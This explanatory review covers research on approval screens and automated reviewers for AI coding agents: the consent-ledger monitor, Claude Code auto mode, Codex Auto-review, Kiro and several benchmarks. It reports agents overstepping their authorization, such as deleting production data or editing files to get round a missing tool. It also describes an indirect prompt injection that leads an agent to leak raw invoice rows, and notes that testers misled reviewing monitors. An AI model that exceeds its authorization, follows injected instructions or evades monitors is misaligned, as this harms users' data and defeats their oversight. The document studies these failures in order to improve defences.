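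Reviewers also struggle most with working out effects from text. In the Microsoft survey by Tao and colleagues, the only question that participants rated as both very important and very hard to answer was whether a change breaks code elsewhere. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative approval requests, which showed commands rather than their effects on files, contributed to 31 of their 290 reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, because people who keep getting requests they can't interpret tend to turn the requests off.

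A list of predicted effects can omit things a reviewer needs to know. Two versions of a login page can behave identically today even though one stores passwords unencrypted, so a reviewer may still need to see how the agent did the job. Every action also has many trivial effects, such as new log entries and temporary files, and whoever builds the list has to decide which to leave out. The prediction may be wrong, because tools that analyse code or preview operations can miss effects. For these reasons, supporters usually want reviewers to see the predicted effects alongside the exact action.

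Long before language-model agents existed, psychologists and engineers were studying whether people make better decisions when they see such predictions. Most of these studies used simulated military tasks.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Much of that research starts from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) explains the theory's three levels with examples from military flying. A pilot first perceives what is there, such as three enemy aircraft close together. The pilot then understands what that formation, in that place, indicates about the enemy's objectives. Finally, the pilot projects what will happen next, such as how likely the aircraft are to attack.

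Each level depends on the one before. A reviewer who misreads a file name will misunderstand the command and mispredict its result. But correct perception doesn't guarantee correct projection. The reviewer of the customer deletion could read every character of the command and still expect it to remove a few hundred accounts. A conventional approval request helps with perception but leaves understanding and projection to the reviewer.

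In 2014, Chen and colleagues adapted the theory into a model of what an agent should show the person supervising it. At the first level, the agent shows its current state, goals and proposed action. The second level adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are. The three levels correspond roughly to a plan, a plan with reasons and a plan with predicted effects.

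*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the three levels as independent, so a designer could show the proposed action and its expected outcome without the reasoning. Bhaskara reports that Chen and colleagues suggested this for urgent decisions, but that nobody had tested it by 2017.

### Experiments that add predictions to a plan

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of the model. Participants directed a group of uncrewed air, sea and ground vehicles defending a base. For each mission, an agent recommended a Plan A and a fallback Plan B, and the participant chose between them. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. Plan A was the wrong choice in three of every eight missions because of outside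 information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

The simplest display showed only the basic plan. The next one added the agent's reasoning, including the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles. The fullest display also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Bhaskara reports the rates for the two fuller displays and the gain over the basic plan. The first column of this table is calculated from those figures.

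| | Plan only | Plan and reasoning | Plan, reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Plan A when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |

Participants accepted 45% of the wrong plans when they saw only the plan, and 19% with the fullest display. They took no longer to decide and reported no heavier workload.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that predicted outcomes caused them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes the top level as projections that include uncertainty, while Bhaskara classes the added material as uncertainty alone. A participant who is warned that fog might slow a vehicle learns where the agent could be wrong, but not what will happen if the vehicle goes.

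A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated the effect of projected outcomes from that of uncertainty. The first display gave the plan with reasoning, the second added projected outcomes, and the third added uncertainty. Participants performed best with the third display, but they took longer to decide as the displays showed more information. Bhaskara notes that the version available in 2017 gave no statistical tests for the acceptance rates, so it is unclear how much the projections contributed.

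Two other experiments that showed participants projected outcomes had opposite results. Selkowitz and colleagues had participants monitor a simulated robot carrying supplies for a squad of soldiers. When the display included the robot's predictions of how its actions would affect its time and resources, participants were better at explaining its actions and anticipating its future state. Endsley's theory would lead us to expect this improvement in projection, but participants had no proposals to approve or reject. In one experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. Those who saw a bar graph of each route's predicted total resource use burned more fuel than those who saw only the reasoning.

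*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger test, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. For each mission, a program recommended one of two vehicles, and its advice was wrong a quarter of the time. The basic display showed how the program weighted travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller display added its calculations for both vehicles and the projected effect of conditions such as rain.

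Among students who weren't told how confident the program was, the fuller display raised acceptance of good advice from 85% to 91%, but rejection of bad advice only from 72% to 73%. Nearly all of the gain in overall accuracy therefore came from accepting good advice. Students also decided about a second faster, trusted the program more and became more inclined to agree with it. An approval request exists mainly to stop bad actions, and the predictions barely improved students' ability to reject bad advice.

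The fuller display contained evidence of the program's errors. If the program overlooked the rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the program's bar graph. But the graph also presented the resulting wrong score as a finished calculation. The projected outcome came from the same faulty reasoning as the recommendation, so it supported the recommendation. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, the agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, and the fullest display pointed to specific doubts that participants could check. That may be why participants there rejected more of the wrong plans, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

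This suggests that the prediction in an approval request should come from something other than the agent. An agent that mistakes other resources for duplicates will repeat that mistake in its prediction. Terraform's own preview would have listed the production database regardless of the agent's mistake.

Reviews of the wider research find a benefit on average. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and concluded that showing more of an agent's workings tends to help when people respond to its proposals, without adding to their mental workload. A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, as summarized in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. It also found that people depended more on the automation, as they did in Tatasciore's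 experiment.

The 17 experiments have two limitations as evidence about predicted effects. Twelve used students or other non-experts. All 17 compared displays that each added information to the one before, so none shows how a reviewer would do with only an action and its predicted effects, or whether predictions work better than an equal amount of other information.

### A permitted email that completes a forbidden disclosure

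*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* comes closer to the approval requests AI agents make. It compares a review screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger with a log that contains the same facts.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only." The agent reads a vendor's note in which someone has hidden instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. It follows the instructions and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks for permission to email the file to the auditor.

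The request looks normal because the user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and `report.csv` is an ordinary name for a report. Even with the exact action displayed in full, the reviewer would not see that the email discloses data the user wanted to keep private. To notice that, the reviewer has to connect the attachment with an earlier step and with the original instruction. The paper calls this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

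The ledger shows the user's original restriction, word for word, at the top of the screen. Below it are the file's history and the exact transfer awaiting approval. A statement just above the decision buttons connects the history to the transfer. It begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and adds that the proposed email would send the file to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement. The ledger describes the effect without calling it a violation, so the reviewer decides whether it is one.

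The statement has to come from a trustworthy source, so the agent doesn't write it. A separate monitor records each tool call, its arguments and its observed effects, and ignores the agent's account of what it did. The design assumes an attacker can tamper with documents and emails the agent reads, but not with the recorder or the user's restriction.

The monitor follows data from file to file with a lineage rule. Let L(z) be the ancestry of a file z, meaning all the sources that may have contributed to it. When the agent writes a new file z′ after reading the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of every input:

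L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

In the example, `report.csv` inherits the ancestry of the raw invoices. If the agent then compressed it into an archive with a harmless name, the archive would inherit that ancestry too. The rule is deliberately cautious and counts an input as an ancestor even if nothing from it ended up in the new file, because a false connection is safer than a missing one.

To decide whether the email is allowed, the monitor has to compare the user's restriction with how the outgoing file was derived, which is harder than tracing where its data came from. Tracing alone isn't enough, because a legitimate file of totals is also computed from the raw rows.

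Before a consequential action, the monitor computes the action's combined effect and returns one of three verdicts. The verdict is "unknown" if the monitor's record of the relevant history is incomplete, "violation" if the record is complete and the effect would break the user's restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. A system with only two verdicts would have to treat missing evidence as proof of either safety or harm. Participants in the approval experiment never saw the verdicts, because the experiment was designed to compare ways of presenting evidence.

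### Four screens, 960 decisions

The experiment's 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions about an agent's requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half the requests were harmless and half broke a restriction. Some followed workflows of up to 12 steps.

The first screen was a conventional request with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's restriction and a complete log of events in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but linked them and stated the consequence.

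| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

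The unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that reviewers approve, fell by more than half between the first screen and the last. The 55.0% rate for the conventional request is in line with *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts, depending on the permission system.

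Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers more information. Of the 37 fewer, 14 came with the exact arguments and another 13 with the restriction and the log. The gain from the arguments supports showing reviewers the exact action. The next gain could be due to the restriction, the log or both, because the researchers added them together.

Only the comparison between the log and the ledger tests whether stating the consequence helps, and its result is uncertain. Participants approved ten fewer harmful requests with the ledger than with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may have prevented a substantial share of unsafe approvals, or it may have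 made no difference. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

The evidence that the ledger saved time is a little stronger. The median decision took 5.4 seconds less with the ledger than with the log (interval about 0.1 to 11 seconds). Participants found the two screens about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than a short description. Stating the consequence seems to save reviewers some of the work of connecting events, but they still have to read the evidence.

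The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where linking events should have helped most. With each screen, participants approved 7 of 30 such requests. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. But 7 of 30 is 23%, close to the ledger's overall rate and lower than the log's, so on these small numbers, multi-step cases don't look unusually hard for people.

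### How often the monitor gets it right

Participants in the experiment always saw correct statements. A working system would have to generate the statements, and reviewers would not see any violation that the monitor missed. The researchers therefore tested the monitor separately.

The monitor was tested at 120 points in scripted workflows where the next action would break a restriction, and at 120 similar points where it would not. It flagged 107 of the violations, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless actions and returned "unknown" for 2. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones, so violations spread over several steps were harder for the software as well. Each set of 120 contained five variants of each of 24 templates, so it was less varied than its size suggests.

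The researchers also let the monitor block by itself any action it classified as a violation or unknown. They tested this on two agents based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both small models much less capable than the current best. In 120 runs that contained an attack, the Llama agent carried out 52 forbidden actions without blocking and 6 with it. The Qwen agent's count fell from 58 to 7. With blocking, each agent also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks.

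The researchers removed the monitor's parts one at a time to see which mattered. Detection is the number of cumulative violations the monitor flagged, and the last column shows the forbidden actions the Llama agent carried out.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected | Forbidden actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 6 of 120 |
| No lineage links between files | 48 of 80 | 18 of 120 |
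| No memory of earlier events | 16 of 80 | 31 of 120 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 of 80 | 27 of 120 |
| Incomplete event records | 51 of 80 | 8 of 120 |

The monitor without the user's restriction also raised more false alarms, 15 instead of 5 in 120 harmless cases. A generic warning that an action involves sensitive data is a poor substitute for knowing what the user prohibited. One user may want invoice data sent to an auditor, while for another that may be a serious breach, so a list of predicted effects is most useful next to the instruction those effects have to satisfy.

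When the records were incomplete (partial telemetry), the block still stopped most forbidden actions because it treated unknowns as violations. But the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 83.3% when the records were complete. Gaps like these are likely outside a test environment. An agent that runs a script may cause many file operations in one call, and an outside service may not report what it did with a request. The more of an agent's work goes unrecorded, the more often a cautious system will either stop useful work or send the reviewer an unexplained "unknown".

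Nobody has tested how people respond when the ledger's statement is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that reviewers could trust a confident but incorrect statement too much, and they propose testing this next.

### When harmful actions are rare

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful. The share is probably far smaller in ordinary use, so a screen would prevent less harm relative to the useful work it interrupts.

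Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and exactly one of them is harmful. If reviewers behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the conventional request with the ledger would have these effects:

- Unsafe approvals would fall by 1 × (66 − 29)/120, or about 0.31.
- Wrongful refusals would rise by 999 × (110 − 103)/120, or about 58.

| Per 1,000 requests | Short description | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
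| Harmful requests approved | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Harmless requests refused | 83 | 142 |

For every 3,200 requests, the ledger would prevent about one harmful action and cause about 189 additional wrongful refusals. If the median times were typical, the extra 17 seconds per decision would also add 4.7 hours of review time over 1,000 requests.

The ledger is still worth using if a harmful approval is more than 189 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, ignoring the reviewer's time. If a wrongful refusal means spending a minute explaining it to the agent, losing a production database easily meets that threshold, but an unwanted calendar invitation doesn't. In the experiment's even mix of requests, a harmful approval would need to be only about a fifth as bad as a wrongful refusal. The thresholds differ only because the share of harmful requests does; the screens and the reviewers' error rates are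 the same in both calculations.

In practice, however, error rates would probably change. People who expect to find something wrong in half of all requests look for it. After hundreds of harmless requests, they are likely to approve more readily. They would then wrongly refuse fewer than the example's 58 additional requests, but they would also catch less of the harm.

Tatasciore's experiment offers some evidence for this. Half the students saw a label for each recommendation, and they knew that "highly confident" meant the program was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. With the fuller display, they rejected 75% of the bad recommendations with the lower label and 67% of those with the higher one. Participants in an earlier experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, were told in advance how reliable the advice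 would be. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, a fuller display helped people reject bad advice from a less reliable program, but it didn't eliminate their tendency to accept bad advice from a highly reliable one. Even the 90% label implies an error rate of one in ten, a hundred times the rate in the example.

The reviewers would also differ, because the volunteers judged invented tasks for an invented user. Someone reviewing their own agent knows whether the auditor should get the file, and would probably refuse fewer harmless requests. They might also recognize a harmful request from details a stranger would miss. But they want their work finished, so they might approve requests more readily than the volunteers, who lost nothing by refusing. The estimate of 58 is uncertain in any case, because it scales up a difference of only 7 decisions among 120.

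The prediction's accuracy also matters. The 24.2% unsafe approval rate applies when the ledger's statement is correct. If the monitor misses the connection between `report.csv` and the raw invoices, the reviewer may do no better than with the exact arguments, and might do worse if the screen makes it look as if someone has already checked the file's history.

Showing the ledger less often could improve the trade-off between preventing harmful actions and wrongly refusing safe ones. If software could select a group of requests in which one in 20 was harmful, at the experiment's rates the ledger would cause fewer than four additional wrongful refusals for each harmful action prevented, instead of 189. The other requests would go ahead without a person seeing them, so the result would depend on how many harmful ones the software let through.

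## The case for letting software review each action

Approval requests can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. Supporters of automated review think people stop reading requests that arrive that often, whatever the requests show. They want software to check each action, while people set limits in advance and handle the cases software can't settle.

Approval rates are part of the case for software review. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample, about the same share as in Claude Code. But approval rates alone can't show whether people are careless.

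Many users turn approval requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Of the Kiro sessions, 13.4% started with approvals off. Other users write very broad rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which permits almost anything. Without an automated reviewer, these users' agents would often act with no review.

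### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment comparing people with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

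The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers also did worse later in long sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

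Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in agents that work without stopping. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful to begin with. Anthropic doesn't report how often either reviewer blocked harmless commands in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

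The experiment varied who reviewed the command but not which layer people saw, so it can't show whether testers would have caught more if the prompt had listed the files the command would delete. In the consent-ledger experiment, a fuller display cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but participants made only 12 decisions each. Neither experiment shows whether a better display still helps after 50 requests.

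Anthropic also examined real sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

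### How auto mode decides

Auto mode first applies the user's permission rules, except those broad enough to allow any command. At launch, it also allowed file edits inside the project without a check, because developers can review them later through version control. It sent shell commands and most other consequential actions to a classifier, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier has a fast filter that errs toward blocking and a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flags.

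The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool output because attackers can hide instructions in it. A classifier like this would not have seen the explanation that persuaded Grigorev to let `terraform destroy` go ahead.

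The two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not have agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history stored on the server.

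When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the built-in starting mode in the terminal on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

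### Fewer interruptions at OpenAI and Amazon

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, Auto-review sends the approval request to a separate agent instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

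Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

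Those numbers don't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. In tests with synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

Kiro's version, "Approve for me", first applies any rules the user has set. A language model then reviews the remaining actions, runs those it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers the rest to the user. During a one-week sample at Amazon, rules covered around 70% of actions and the model reviewed around 30%. Of the reviewed actions, about 2% went to the user and under 1% were blocked, so users received roughly six prompts per 1,000 actions. Before the change, Kiro's command-line version prompted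 users on about 158 of every 1,000 tool calls, but that figure comes from a different sample. Giri and Raina don't report how many unsafe actions the model approved.

### When the user hasn't stated the limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, found far more misses than Anthropic had. The researchers built AmPermBench to test how the classifier handles ambiguous requests. It contains 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clean up files, all deliberately vague about scope or risk.

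Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and the paper appeared 11 days later, on 4 April. The test used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, so its results don't describe the current version.

Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorization (115 of 142), partly because its classifier did not review file edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions in the test. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often edited files directly to achieve the same result. Of the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

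In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests on newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The products' reviewers still approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. But 132 of those 143 actions broke rules that were in neither the request nor the output of earlier tool calls. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership.

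Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits and had the products review the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Unauthorized actions approved: original request | Limits stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

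The sample was small, with only 24 unauthorized actions for Claude Code. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always correct and complete, which a real user's instructions may not be. Even so, stating the limits reduced both kinds of error. It also changed what the agents did, and none proposed an unauthorized action in 384 new runs with the limits stated.

Seeing tool output helped the reviewers only when the request stated the user's limits. In a separate comparison across ten model settings, where the request didn't state them, the reviewers missed 58% of unauthorized actions without tool output and 62% with it. When the request did state them, they missed 9% without tool output and 2% with it. A reviewer needs to know who owns a job and whether the user cares who owns it. The consent-ledger monitor also did worse without the user's restriction.

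Codex sometimes approved actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 such actions with a medium risk rating, nearly always noting that the impact was small or reversible. A small effect doesn't show that the user permitted the action.

### Automated reviewers need to know the effects too

A classifier that reads only commands has the same problem as a person who does. `git reset --hard` discards any uncommitted changes to a project's files, which may be nothing or a week's work. Anthropic has since given its classifier the repository's current status before such commands, to show what the agent would discard. The classifier also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination.

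The reviewing software still can't inspect every program a command runs. The developer Simon Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The command looks like routine setup, but the program that fetches the files also steals data. Commenting on Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant requests but wanted more independent evidence.

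*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of hidden harm with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool. One existing safety model, TS-Guard, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe twins, as you would expect from a reviewer that can't tell the two apart.

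Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and records what happens. It gives a reviewing model a short report of the files changed, sensitive files read and network connections attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why. When they used Caper in Claude Code instead of auto mode's classifier, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They used non-Anthropic models for both the agent and the reviewer, so the 62.7% doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

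They also varied what the reviewing model saw, this time outside Claude Code:

| Information for the reviewing model | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects observed in the container | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With predicted effects, the reviewing model prevented slightly more harm than with observed effects, but it remained so uncertain that it blocked most of the harmful commands' safe twins. Observed effects let it tell the two apart. The method depends on being able to undo the command. Caper can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so it cuts off network access while a command runs.

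### Stepping in before an irreversible action

Blocking one bad action may not save the task, because the agent can repeat the mistake in another way. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured whether AI supervisors can correct a failing agent. The agents worked in a simulated online shop, where they had to issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could step in only once per run and didn't know whether the agent would succeed.

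The test used 87 recorded runs, 62 failures and 25 successes. To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state at the point of intervention, made the supervisor's change and let the agent continue five times. They then took the success rate of these continuations and subtracted the success rate when the agent repeated its original action from the same point, so the score excluded recoveries the agent would have made anyway.

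Each of the five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, which raised the success rate on those runs by 31 to 46 percentage points. Four interrupted no more than 3 of the 25 successful runs, and the fifth interrupted 8. With 5 points deducted for each intervention, the average gain across all 87 runs was 18 to 29 points.

The supervisors were therefore much better at noticing trouble than at fixing it. Being able to explain a failure afterwards also didn't guarantee being able to prevent it. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45 points when it could study the whole failed run, but by only 31 when it had to act live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The agents were small models making unintentional errors, so the results may not apply to stronger agents or to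 ones trying to evade supervision.

### Is human code review redundant?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus extends the case for automated review from single actions to finished code. He argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge through a team, at lower cost than people. He thinks having people review agents' code will not work, because the code looks plausible and passes its tests, so reviewers approve it without real scrutiny, and the queue still grows as agents write more. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, while the number of defects that only a person would catch shrinks as agents improve. Monperrus concludes that mandatory human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth.

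His evidence is weakest on whether agents find as many defects as people do. It comes from benchmarks in which agents fix reported bugs or write review comments. He calls for a controlled comparison with human reviewers and writes that without one, "claims about agent superiority or inferiority rest on proxy evidence."

Another objection is that a model may overlook the same mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it. Monperrus proposes requiring several different models to agree. That helps only if the models miss different mistakes, and he lists whether they do as an open research question. He also concedes that attackers can plant instructions in code that influence a reviewing agent, and that nobody has a complete defence.

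Monperrus argues that organizations already let automated tests block releases without naming a person responsible for every verdict, in reply to the objection that someone has to answer for a harmful change. To the objection that reviewers protect a system's overall design, he replies that design documents do this better than line-by-line review. He describes agent reviews as deterministic, but the automated reviewers tested so far are not. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 unauthorized actions three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

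Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. But developers who no longer read routine changes may not know the code well enough to judge what is left to them. OpenAI already has a model review every pull request in its internal repositories, according to the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. The company hired experienced engineers to evaluate the model, but even they found it very hard to tell whether a comment was right when they didn't maintain the code.

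### What people would still review

Automated review can reduce the number of requests people have to read and increase the share that are harmful. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the software has the error rates Anthropic measured at launch. It would flag 83% of the harmful requests, or about 8, and 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. A person who reviewed every flagged request would read about 48 instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be harmful. The other one or two harmful actions would run without anyone seeing them.

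At that rate, a slower, more detailed screen such as the consent ledger is much easier to justify. But the flagged requests would probably be harder to judge than the ones in the ledger experiment, because the software would already have handled the easy cases.

People may need more than the exact command to make these decisions. In one of Kiro's examples, the software has repeatedly blocked the agent and now asks the user about `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, a command that displays the keys to a cloud account. The request includes the command and a note that Kiro's safety check flagged it. The user would also need to know why the agent is trying to read the keys and where they could be sent. Monperrus would give people a structured summary of what the reviewing agents agreed on, so their decisions would depend on how good the summary is.

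People who set limits in advance also have to choose a layer. A rule against `terraform destroy` is easy to enforce, but an agent could delete the same database through the AWS tool, just as the agents in AmPermBench edited files when they lacked the usual command. A rule against deleting the production database covers every way of deleting it, but the software can enforce that rule only if it can determine, before a command runs, whether the command would delete the database.

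## Can analysis of the code show what a change affects?

Static analysis tools can predict some effects of an agent's edit by examining the old and new versions of the program without running either. Some compare the structure of the two versions. Others trace which parts of the program depend on the edited lines, and a few try to prove whether the two versions ever behave differently. The deeper analyses give reviewers more direct answers, but they take longer and handle less code.

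Hanam, Mesbah and Holmes (2019), in *Aiding Code Change Understanding with Semantic Change Impact Analysis*, use as their running example a JavaScript function that computes the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle. A shortened version of the edit looks like this:

```
  function hypLength(a, b) {
-   if (a == null || b == null) return undefined;
+   if (!a || !b) return undefined;
    return Math.sqrt(Math.pow(a, 2) + Math.pow(b, 2));
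  }
```

The old check returns `undefined`, JavaScript's marker for a missing value, when a caller leaves out one of the sides. The new check also returns `undefined` when a side is zero, because `!a` is true in JavaScript when `a` is zero, although it looks like a tidier way to write the old check. The call `hypLength(0, 4)` used to return 4 and now returns `undefined`. A map program that used the function to measure distances would fail whenever one point lay due north of another. The calls in the original listing use sides of 3 and 4 and sides of 6 and 8, so they would not expose the bug.

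A line diff shows one removed line and one added line. A reviewer can find the bug there only if they remember how JavaScript treats zero.

### Comparing syntax trees

A syntax tree represents a program's structure. Each function, condition and variable name is a node, with any parts attached below it. A tree diff compares the syntax trees of the old and new code instead of the lines of text, so it ignores changes in spacing and layout.

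GumTree, a widely used tree diff, first matches nodes in the old tree with nodes in the new one. Known techniques then turn the matches into an edit script, a list of operations that convert the old tree into the new one. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) explains that each operation inserts, deletes, updates or moves part of the tree. For the hypotenuse function, a tree diff would show that two negations had replaced two `null` comparisons. That is more precise than the line diff, but it still doesn't show how the change affects inputs of zero.

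Tree diffs help most when code moves. If an agent moves a 60-line function and changes one number in it, a line diff may show 60 deleted lines and 60 added ones. A tree diff can show one move and one update, which makes the changed number much harder to miss.

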